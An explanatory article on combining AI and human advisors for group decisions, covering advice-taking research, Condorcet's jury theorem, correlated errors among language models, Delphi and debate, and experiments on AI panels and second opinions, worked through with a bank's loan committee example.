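# Using several AI and human advisors to improve group decisions

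## Why decision-makers consult several advisors

People and groups often ask for advice before making a hard decision. A patient sees a doctor, a company hires consultants, and more and more people ask an AI model. If they consult more than one advisor, they also have to decide how the advisors will work. The advisors may answer separately, read and criticise each other's answers, or argue opposite sides in front of the decision-makers. Psychologists and management researchers have studied advice for decades, but most experiments with AI advisors date from 2024 or later.

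The *decision-maker* is the person or group that makes the final choice after hearing advice. An *advisor*, human or AI, gives a recommendation but does not make the choice. A *panel* is several advisors who get the same question, and a *second opinion* is a further recommendation on that question from a different advisor. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) count any opinion or information that an advisor shares about a specific decision as advice, so advice can also be a fact that the decision-maker lacked.

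Suppose a committee of three people at a bank approves or refuses loans. For each application, an AI model gives them a yes or a no. The model is right 75% of the time, where "right" means yes to an applicant who would repay and no to one who would not. The example is simpler than real lending, where a bank usually loses more on a bad loan than on a good one it turned away, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

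### How researchers measure the effect of advice

The standard experiment is the *judge-advisor system*, which psychologists introduced in 1995 to study advice apart from everything else that goes on in a group. It has three steps:

1. A person, the "judge", answers a question alone.
2. The judge sees an advisor's answer.
3. The judge gives a final answer, and is free to keep the first one, move towards the advice or adopt it outright.

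With both answers in hand, the researcher can work out how far the advice moved the judge. For numerical questions the usual measure is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

A loan officer estimates an applicant's yearly income at 40,000, hears 70,000 from a colleague and settles on 50,000. The officer has moved a third of the way towards the colleague's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of one third. People gave advice roughly that weight on average in the experiments that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed. If the two estimates are independent and equally good, each should get a weight of one half, so people generally give advice too little weight. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's.

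This finding may not carry over to the loan committee, which faces a yes-or-no choice. Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence that people discount advice in such choices. In one experiment, participants forecasting whether a share price would go up or down relied on their advisors more than the advisors' track records warranted. Being in a group seems to have the opposite effect, as people in groups felt more confident and used advice less. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger in a three-person committee. Most of the studies in the review tested individuals, and about four in five were laboratory experiments, typically with an anonymous advisor, a decision within minutes and no choice about whether to receive advice.

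Many experiments with AI advisors don't ask participants for an initial answer before showing them the advice. In *Does More Advice Help?*, for example, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) showed people a film review together with an AI model's verdict on whether it was positive or negative, and asked only for a final answer. This matches how people use such tools, but when a participant gives the same wrong answer as the model, researchers can't tell whether the advice caused her mistake or she would have made it anyway. Skipping the initial answer may also change behaviour, since people who had formed no estimate of their own ended up closer to the advice in several of the studies that Kämmer and colleagues cover.

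### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A decision-maker can go wrong with advice in two ways. *Over-reliance* is following a recommendation that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right. For the loan committee there are four possible outcomes:

| | Committee follows the advice | Committee rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
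| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Correct decision |

The bottom right cell applies only when there are two options. A committee choosing among five interest rates could reject a bad recommendation and still pick a bad rate.

Over 100 applications, the model gives 75 right recommendations and 25 wrong ones. Suppose the committee rejects 10% of the right ones and follows 60% of the wrong ones. It then makes 67.5 correct decisions by following good advice and 10 more by rejecting bad advice, 77.5 in all, a little better than if it had copied the model every time. More generally, if $u$ is the share of right recommendations that the committee rejects and $o$ the share of wrong ones that it follows, the number of correct decisions is

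$$75(1-u) + 25(1-o)$$

and this exceeds 75 only when $1-o > 3u$. In words, the committee has to catch bad recommendations at more than three times the rate at which it throws out good ones. The factor of three is just the ratio of 75 to 25. For a model that is right 90% of the time it would be nine, so human oversight of a better model has to be a good deal more discriminating before it adds anything.

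Making people more suspicious of AI is therefore not enough. If a new procedure cuts over-reliance on the 25 bad recommendations by twelve percentage points but raises under-reliance on the 75 good ones by four, the committee makes exactly as many correct decisions as before. Lu and colleagues note that "cognitive forcing functions", design features that push people to think before they accept a recommendation, have reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The committee needs a way to tell the bad recommendations from the good ones, and consulting another advisor is one possible way.

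### What another advisor can add

Decision-makers may consult several advisors in the hope that their errors will cancel. If two analysts put the default rate on a class of loans at 12% and 20% and the truth is 15%, their average of 16% is closer than either estimate. For yes-or-no questions, a majority vote can also correct errors, since two models that are right outvote one that is wrong. The arrangement suited to this is the *separate second opinion*, in which each advisor answers without seeing the others' answers. In the advice-taking research that Lu and colleagues survey, several pieces of advice improved accuracy most when they were independent. Errors cancel less when they are correlated, meaning that the advisors tend to be wrong on the same questions.

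A second advisor may also know something the first doesn't. The branch manager may have heard that the applicant's main customer is about to close, which a model couldn't have learned from the application file. Kämmer and colleagues report that managers and entrepreneurs seek more advice when they face more uncertainty, and that people in an experiment found advisors who had information the others lacked more attractive. But group members may each know a useful fact and never mention it. In *facilitated discussion*, a human or AI *facilitator* addresses this problem by managing the conversation and prompting people to share what they know, without arguing for an answer.

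In *peer review among advisors*, the advisors criticise or rank each other's answers before anyone produces a final one. Like the separate second opinion, this is meant to catch errors. A reviewer might find a mistake and explain what is wrong, rather than just outvote it. Reviewers can also add information that the first advisor missed.

The remaining benefit is that advisors can challenge the committee's view. Suppose the committee agrees on yes after two minutes. It may well be right, but nobody has looked for reasons to refuse. The committee could appoint a *devil's advocate*, who argues against a position regardless of personal belief. It could also hold a *debate*, in which two advisors argue for opposite answers and the committee picks between them. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which conflict between advisors made judges less inclined to trust any single advisor blindly.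 However, an advisor told to object may also object to good recommendations. If the committee can't tell a strong objection from one that is only well worded, it will replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

These benefits can interfere with each other. An advisor who has read a colleague's answer can correct it, but can also copy it, leaving the committee with only one independent opinion. This copying is usually called *conformity*, which means changing an answer because others hold a different one, whether or not their reasons are good. A decision-maker who wants both independence and discussion should probably collect separate answers first and let the advisors talk afterwards.

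### Two procedures that share the name "debate"

In a debate before a judge, each advisor argues an assigned side. For example, one model argues for approving a loan application and another argues for refusing it, even if both would have recommended approval when asked alone. The judge hears the arguments and chooses. Researchers have studied debate largely as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do.

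In *multi-agent debate*, several AI models answer the question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds, and the process ends with a vote or a shared answer. Nobody assigns the models sides, so if three models all say yes in the first round, none of them argues for no and the committee receives a unanimous yes. A judge is optional, and people who use the result typically see it only at the end.

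A finding about debate before a judge doesn't transfer to multi-agent debate. An experiment on debate before a judge measures whether someone who hears both sides picks the right answer more often, whereas the usual experiment on multi-agent debate tests whether the models' final answer is more accurate than their first ones.

### Where these arrangements come from

The devil's advocate began as an office in the Catholic Church. When the Church considered whether to declare someone a saint, an official called the Promoter of the Faith, nicknamed *advocatus diaboli*, had to argue against it, looking for flaws in the candidate's character and holes in the evidence. He had to do this whether or not he personally doubted the candidate, and the modern role has the same requirement.

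The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, developed the *Delphi method*. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) sought the most reliable consensus of a group of experts by using a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between them. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes three features of the method. Participants don't learn who holds which opinion. They answer in several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers, usually statistical. The group's final opinion is also a statistic, such as the median.

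*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers focus on the interquartile range, the span that holds the middle half of the answers. Suppose eight experts forecast the default rate on a new type of loan and answer 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 15%. The middle half runs from 4% to 6.5%, so the experts who said 2, 7 and 15% would have to defend or reconsider their figures. The expert at 15% might know about a coming factory closure, and the procedure lets her say so without confronting a room of colleagues.

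Dalkey found that opinions usually converged markedly from round to round. But people may change their answers because they have read a good argument or because they dislike being the outlier, and the spread of answers shrinks either way. RAND, which had invented Delphi, later published Sackman's report on the method. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman thought more rigorous questionnaire techniques should replace it except for informal use. Multi-agent debate closely resembles Delphi, with rounds of answers, feedback and revision, so convergence among models is also hard to interpret. However, the models usually receive each other's full answers, while Delphi participants might see little more than a summary.

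Companies now sell several of these arrangements. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, announced Model Council on 5 February 2026. The user picks three AI models and asks one question, which each model answers independently. Another model then compares the answers in a table showing where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them mentioned. Users can also open each full answer, according to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*. At launch, only Max plan subscribers could use the feature, and only on the web. The plan cost about 200 euros a month, according to LeBigData (2026).

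Perplexity promised a "more accurate, higher-confidence answer" in an announcement reproduced by LeBigData, but gave no figures. Claims of higher accuracy and higher confidence need separate evidence. CIOL suggests that users can move faster when the models agree and investigate further when they don't. LeBigData warns that an answer can look more reliable than it is when several models agree on it. Both could be right, depending on how often the models make the same mistakes.

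Microsoft followed in March 2026 with two multi-model modes for Researcher, the report-writing agent in its Copilot assistant (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, Microsoft blog). In Critique, one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it. In the other mode, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a third model summarises where they agree and differ. Confusingly, Microsoft also uses the name Model Council for this mode, and it restricts access to customers in its Frontier early-access programme.

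Microsoft tested Critique on 100 research tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the grader. Reports with a reviewer scored higher than single-model reports on all four of the benchmark's criteria, including by 2.58 points on factual accuracy. I think this is decent evidence that the reports got better, although Microsoft was testing its own product and the grader was an AI. It is not evidence about the decisions people make after reading the reports.

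Better advice can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the bank replaces its single model with a panel whose majority is right 80% of the time. The committee still rejects 10% of the right recommendations, but because the panel's agreement impresses it, it now follows 80% of the wrong ones, up from 60%. Out of 100 applications, it gets 72 right by following good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice. That makes 76 correct decisions, compared with 77.5 when it used the single, less accurate model.

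## Choosing how many advisors to ask

A panel's majority can be right 80% of the time even if no single member is right that often. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed how in 1785, and his *jury theorem* is still the main argument for asking more advisors. The argument depends on advisors making different mistakes, but AI models make many of the same ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

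The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every advisor is right with the same probability $p$, that $p$ is above one half, and that the advisors err independently, so that learning that one of them is wrong gives no clue about the rest. If all of this holds, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For an odd number $n$ of advisors, the majority is right with probability

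$$P(n) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose the bank replaces the loan committee's model, which was right 75% of the time, with three cheaper ones that are each right 70% of the time and err independently. All three are right on 34.3% of applications ($0.7^3$) and exactly two are right on 44.1% ($3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3$), so the majority is right on 78.4%, compared with 75% for the single model. A majority of five such models would be right on 83.7%.

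A panel that decides by vote should have an odd number of members. Two of these models agree on the right answer for 49% of applications and disagree on 42%. If the committee tosses a coin whenever they disagree, it gets half of those right, for a total accuracy of 70%, the same as with one model. For the same reason, adding a fourth model to three doesn't make the vote more accurate. A second or fourth model can still show the committee which applications deserve a closer look.

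The theorem also implies that adding advisors makes the majority less accurate when each is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Few people would knowingly choose such advisors, but even advisors with a good average may do little better than chance on some questions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with 14 advisors. If each is right 70% of the time on every question, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. If instead each is right 89% of the time on half the questions and 51% on the other half, the average is still 70%, but the majority is right only 76.5% of the time. The extra advisors barely improve accuracy on the hard questions, which are the ones the group wanted help with.

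### When advisors share their mistakes

Of the theorem's assumptions, independence is the one most likely to fail. To see what that costs, suppose that on half of the applications all five models give one shared answer, as if they were a single model, and on the other half they err independently. The majority is then right on

$$0.5 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 83.7\% = 76.8\%$$

of applications. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the general form: if the advisors share one answer with probability $\rho$, the panel's error rate is $\rho$ times the error rate of one advisor plus $1-\rho$ times that of an independent panel.

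| Advisors, each right 70% of the time | Majority right if independent | Majority right if they share one answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.1% |

With this much sharing, the three cheap models together are less accurate than the single 75% model they replaced. Enlarging the panel cannot raise its accuracy above 85%, because on half the applications the advisors' answers amount to one opinion.

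Shared answers also make a unanimous vote less reliable. In this model, five AI models that all agree are right only 74% of the time, since most unanimous votes come from the applications where they share an answer. The majority in a 4–1 vote is right 93% of the time, because the AI models can only split when they are working independently. Real panels don't switch between fully shared and fully independent answers, so in practice a unanimous vote is rarely less reliable than a divided one. But shared mistakes still produce unanimous votes, and the votes alone don't reveal them.

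The correlation between two advisors' errors isn't enough to determine how often the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues describe a panel of three in which everyone is right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and everyone is wrong 20% of the time. Each advisor is right 70% of the time and the errors have a correlation of about 0.52, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than if the errors were independent. This is because, unless all three advisors are wrong, at most one is, and the other two outvote it. Correlation usually makes the majority less accurate, but a group that wants to know by how much should count the majority's mistakes directly.

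### Averaging numerical estimates

For numerical estimates the effect of correlation is exact. Suppose each advisor's estimate of a default rate has variance $s^2$ and any two advisors' errors have correlation $r$. The sum of $n$ estimates has variance $ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2$, with one term for each advisor and one for each pair. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$s^2\left[\frac{1-r}{n} + r\right]$$

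The first term shrinks as the panel grows, but the second doesn't depend on $n$. If a single estimate typically misses by 4 percentage points, the average of five independent ones misses by about 1.8. With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the average misses by 3.3, and even a thousand advisors would only reduce that to 3.1.

Statisticians often express this as an *effective number* of advisors, the number of independent advisors whose average would be as precise:

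$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five advisors with a correlation of $r = 0.6$ are worth about 1.5 independent advisors, and adding more can never raise that number above $1/r$, here about 1.7. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the same formula to votes, where it describes the variance of the vote count and so is only a guide to accuracy. In both cases, the formula leaves out any error that all advisors share on every question. If every model underestimates defaults by three points because its training data came from a boom, the average will also be three points too low.

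### How often language models err together

Researchers have measured shared errors mainly among large language models, the type of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and checked how often they had picked the same wrong option. Across pairs drawn from 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance when there are three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

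That measure is no use to the loan committee, because two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question necessarily agree. Counting how often two models agree overall doesn't work either, since two accurate models mostly agree by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. Their measure takes the agreement beyond what the two models' accuracies would produce by chance and divides it by the largest possible excess:

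$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two independent models that are each right 75% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 62.5% of applications. If the bank's two models match on 85%, then $\kappa$ is $(85-62.5)/(100-62.5) = 0.6$. For yes-or-no answers from equally accurate models, $\kappa$ equals the correlation $r$ above. On multiple-choice questions, the full version of $\kappa$ also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

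The most thorough study of a whole panel is *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. A simulated panel of models with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors was right on about 94%.

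Five judges provided 90% of the independence that nine did. By the formula, three would provide a little over three quarters. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge disagreed.

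The best of the nine models scored 71.8% alone, about the same as the whole panel, and on two similar datasets the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern for 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so that option often won the vote.

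This comparison is a bit unfair to the panels, because using the best model requires knowing which one it is. Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5%, so a person who picked one at random would, on average, have scored four or five points below the panel. A bank with a few hundred past applications can find out which model is best and may not need the panel. Without such records, the panel at least protects the bank from picking a bad model.

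Correlations can be even higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. The gap between people and models might be smaller than it looks, because the human range comes from earlier research on different questions and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

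### What makes models differ

Choosing models from different developers reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company matched on their errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger collection and 2.2 in the smaller one. Accuracy had a stronger effect in the smaller collection, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched other models' errors about 5.5 points more often. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer gave slightly fewer effective votes than the full panel.

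Most of Kohli's models date from 2024 or 2025, but newer results support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.42 between the most advanced models of different providers, compared with 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checking model from a second family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it checked. Pairing a model that was reluctant to commit with a decisive one did produce different errors. This result comes from six configurations, and the paper treats it as an observation rather than a law.

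Sharing a base architecture matters more. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both erred, a common architecture raised the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer by 7.6 points. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other that can also process images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both erred. For a model from Google and one from Writer, the rate was 99.9%, although neither company had announced any connection. Choosing models trained on different data ought to help, but companies with proprietary models seldom disclose enough about the data for outsiders to check.

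Mixing strong and weak models produces more varied mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that the most advanced models shared fewer errors with openly downloadable models than the models in either group shared with one another. But the weaker models are wrong more often, and the most independent panel didn't always have the most accurate majority. Using a different kind of AI may not make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models" built for grading and found that the two kinds made correlated errors.

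Asking one model several times, or in several ways, is the cheapest option but the least useful. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. None of these changed the effective number of judges by more than 0.03. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it from 2.2 to 1.9. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* explains why taking more samples eventually stops helping. As samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so the panel is right exactly when that answer is right.

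Many products instead assign each copy of a model a persona, such as a cautious accountant or a sales manager. In *More Is Not More* (2026), personas substantially widened the range of opinions from all seven models tested. Using many different personas widened it more than adding detail to a few, which had little effect. However, *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) simulated between 50 and 1,100 personas answering a personality questionnaire and found that adding more never covered the full range of real people's answers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave models the demographic profiles of 50 human participants in a game where players sometimes gained by choosing differently from each other, but the models' choices still differed far less than people's did.

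None of those three experiments tested whether the models made different *errors*. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) comes closer. It found that personas changed which multiple-choice questions a model got right, even when the persona had no bearing on the subject. That could make a panel of personas more useful than a panel of identical copies, or the irrelevant details may only make the model miss questions it would otherwise have got right. A bank considering personas should compare the vote of five personas with the vote of five samples without personas before it relies on them.

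An advisor with different information, like the branch manager who has heard about the applicant's customer, is a more promising source of independence. People also seem to differ from each other more than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones, roughly twice the figure for his nine models. This estimate is rough because he built the human panels by sampling from the pooled labels.

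### Why larger panels disagree more

Suppose the bank somehow finds seven independent models that are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right on 87.4% of applications. But all seven are right on only 8.2% and all seven are wrong on about 0.02%, so the committee sees the models disagree on the remaining 91.7%, which is more often than the majority is right.

Sasahara and colleagues worked out when this happens. As a panel grows, two probabilities shrink towards zero, and the question is which gets there first:

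1. *The panel shows no dissent.* With $q = 1-p$, this has probability $p^n + q^n$. Since $p$ is larger than $q$, the second term soon becomes negligible, and each further advisor multiplies the probability by about $p$.
2. *The majority is wrong.* In a large panel, the likeliest way for this to happen is a near tie. A particular arrangement of $n/2$ right and $n/2$ wrong answers has probability $(pq)^{n/2}$, and there are roughly $2^n$ such arrangements, ignoring factors that grow or shrink much more slowly. The product is $(2\sqrt{pq})^n$, so each further advisor multiplies the probability by about $2\sqrt{pq}$.

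As advisors are added, the chance of an undivided panel and the chance of a wrong majority shrink at the same rate when $p = 2\sqrt{pq}$. Squaring gives $p^2 = 4pq$, so $p = 4q$, and since $p + q = 1$, $p = 4/5$. At 70% accuracy the multipliers are 0.70 for an undivided panel and 0.92 for a wrong majority, so unanimity becomes unlikely faster than error does, and the chance of at least one dissenter eventually exceeds the chance of a correct majority. At 90% accuracy the multipliers are 0.90 and 0.60, and a correct majority remains more likely than dissent. This is also true at exactly 80%, where seven advisors have a correct majority 96.7% of the time and at least one dissenter 79.0% of the time.

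Sasahara and colleagues mostly use a stricter definition, in which a panel is visibly divided only if each side has at least two votes. Seven advisors who are each right 70% of the time would be visibly divided in 66.7% of cases. At that level of accuracy, the chance of a visible division doesn't exceed the majority's accuracy until the panel has 14 members. The boundary of 4/5 is the same under both definitions.

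The point where one percentage passes the other probably matters little in practice, because a divided panel can still have a correct majority. In the example, the majority is right 86% of the time when at least one model dissents. More importantly, a committee with seven advisors should expect disagreement nearly every time and not treat it as a malfunction.

The size of the majority is more informative. For independent advisors of equal accuracy, a majority that leads by $d$ votes is right with probability

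$$\frac{1}{1 + (q/p)^d}$$

If each advisor is 70% accurate, the majority has a 70% chance of being right when it leads by one vote, 93% when it leads by three and 99% when it leads by five. The formula doesn't include the number of advisors, so a 4–3 vote among seven models is exactly as reliable as one model's opinion. The bank learns only that the case is hard from the six extra models it paid for.

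The expected amount of dissent can also help test whether advisors are independent. If seven models that are each 70% accurate disagree on far fewer than 92% of applications, they may be sharing errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 32% of items, whereas independent judges of their average accuracy would all be right on only about 3%. Easy questions also produce agreement, so the bank should compare applications of similar difficulty before concluding that the models share errors. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisors, each 70% accurate, and found that strong dependence (a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden scores that decided whether each advisor was right) reduced the share of questions with visible divisions from 95% to 63%. It also made a unanimous wrong answer about 300,000 times as likely, raising its frequency to one question in 66.

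### How people use a panel

The discussion so far has treated the vote as the final decision, but in practice people see the advice and make up their own minds. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use the advice. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each of them 50 cases of one of three prediction tasks: whether an American adult in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered, saw the advice and answered again, as in the judge-advisor system.

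In the main study, 260 participants had a panel of one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that makes a prediction through a series of branching tests. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were right on 35 of the 50 cases, so the advisors in larger panels were no more accurate. GPT-4o, a language model, turned the main factors behind each tree's prediction into a short explanation. Participants saw the AIs one at a time and had to identify the factors each one mentioned, which made it hard to skim the explanations.

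Without advice, people were right 64% of the time. On the income task, those with three AIs reached 73.7%, compared with 70.6% for those with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% with three AIs and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task, although the dating result came close to significance. The experiment makes a large benefit from the larger panel unlikely, but it had only about 30 participants for each combination of task and panel size, so it could easily have missed a benefit of one or two points.

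The way the AIs voted affected participants far more than the number of AIs did. The table shows how often participants who first disagreed with the AI, or with the majority of the panel, switched to its answer. The bottom row shows the accuracy to expect from each vote if the AIs were independent.

| | One AI | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
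| Reoffending | 33% | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| *Accuracy of the majority if independent* | *70%* | *93%* | *70%* | *99%* | *93%* | *70%* |

Unanimous AI panels strongly influenced participants. On the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 60% of the time when one AI agreed with them. The improvement was similar on the other two tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenter relieves the pressure to conform, and they recommend that panels show minority views.

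On the income task, a dissenter reduced over-reliance but also increased under-reliance. Participants who had started with the wrong answer accepted a correct unanimous panel's answer 90% of the time, but a correct 2–1 majority's answer only 46% of the time. These effects can't be attributed entirely to the dissenter, because cases on which AIs split are likely to be harder than the rest, and Tsuchiya and Baba didn't control which cases produced a split.

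When the five-AI panel split 3–2, people's accuracy didn't improve on any of the three tasks, whereas it improved on all three after a 4–1 vote. Their confidence also fell after a 3–2 vote on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute these results to confusion from conflicting opinions. Some of this reaction may be sensible, since a 3–2 majority among independent advisors provides only as much evidence as one advisor. But participants followed that majority 12 to 24 percentage points less often than other participants followed a single AI. Participants also followed a 4–1 vote less often than a 3–0 vote, which provides the same amount of evidence by the same arithmetic. People seem to discount a majority too much when they see dissent. The gap goes in the same direction on every task, although Tsuchiya and Baba didn't test these comparisons and different people saw the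 different panels.

Whether this counts as conformity depends on why people switched. Psychologists distinguish *informational* conformity, following others because they are probably right, from *normative* conformity, following them to fit in. Most of what Tsuchiya and Baba observed looks informational, and following a reliable majority is often correct. They found some signs of social pressure, such as a comment from one participant who "had to go along" with the majority. Among those who judged reoffending with five AIs, people who reported more pressure also switched more often. But average ratings of pressure were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 in every condition. In a second study with 88 new participants, giving the three AIs names, human faces and a conversational tone did not change average accuracy or reliance.

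Participants would probably have done better by copying the majority of the AIs. People with one AI were right 70.6% of the time on the income task, about the same as if they had copied it, and 64% of the time on the dating task, where copying would have given 70%. If the AIs' errors had been independent, copying the majority would have given 78.4% with three AIs and 83.7% with five. But the AIs were decision trees from the same random forest, trained on one set of 500 cases, so they presumably shared some errors and the real figures are likely lower.

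The comparison does not have to assume independence. When participants initially disagreed with a three-AI majority on the income task, they kept their own answer in 38% of the cases where the majority was wrong and 35% of the cases where it was right. The figures were 68% and 57% for reoffending and 58% and 52% for dating, so participants could barely tell good advice from bad. At those rates, their judgement beats copying the majority only if the majority is right in fewer than about 53% of the disputed cases. A majority that is clearly more accurate than people's first answers will be right more often than that. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research with human advisors in which simple averaging or voting also usually beat people's own attempts to pick the best advice.

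It is probably not worth showing the loan committee more than three models side by side. If the bank wants to use five or more, it would be better to have software count the votes and show the committee the result and the margin, with an explanation that some dissent is normal. Sasahara and colleagues list this among the presentations that researchers should compare, but they haven't tested it on people. The bank can already check whether extra models would improve accuracy by running the candidate models on old applications and counting how often adding the third, fourth and fifth would have corrected a wrong majority.

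## Adding a second opinion to an AI recommendation

A bank that already trusts a model may want a check on it rather than a panel that votes. The bank's committee sees the model's recommendation alongside a second opinion from a colleague or another model. If the two disagree, no vote settles the matter, so the committee must decide which to believe.

### Three experiments with film reviews

Lu and colleagues ran three experiments on this arrangement and registered their analysis plans in advance. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and asked them to judge whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. The AI model was right on 15 of the 20, the same accuracy as the loan committee's model.

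The second opinions came from real people. Before the first experiment, 34 other workers judged the reviews without seeing the AI's verdicts. From these workers, Lu and colleagues picked the three who agreed with the AI most (on an average of 77% of reviews), three who agreed on about half, and the three who agreed least (30%).

In the first experiment, 428 participants saw either the AI's verdict alone or the verdict plus a judgement from a worker in one of these groups. All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. When the second opinion came from the workers who agreed with the AI most, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. Both shifts tended to be larger when the workers disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. Participants took longer to decide when they saw opinions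 from the workers who agreed with the AI half the time or less.

This was a harsh test of second opinions, because some of them must have been inaccurate. A worker who agrees with a 75% accurate AI on only 30% of reviews can be right at most 55% of the time, and only if the AI is correct every time they agree. Few decision-makers would knowingly consult such an advisor. However, the workers who agreed with the AI most could have been very accurate, and their opinions didn't improve decisions either.

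The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the stated source of the second opinion matters. Some participants read that it came from another worker, others that it came from a second AI model trained with a different algorithm. The opinions were in fact the same human judgements as before, and the label made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions. Two of these groups were also significantly less accurate than people who saw only the AI's verdict: those who saw high-agreement opinions labelled as AI, and those who saw low-agreement opinions labelled as human. These two groups differed in both label and level of agreement, so the difference between them and the other two may be chance. Still, the two experiments together give no sign that always showing a second opinion helps, and some sign that it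 hurts.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) supports the finding about labels. It plots data from an earlier experiment in which Vodrahalli and colleagues deceived participants about the source of advice. The plot shows that people changed their beliefs by similar amounts whether the advice was labelled as human or AI. Both results are only about labels. A real second model would share some of the first model's mistakes, so it would disagree with fewer of the wrong recommendations than the human judgements in these experiments may have.

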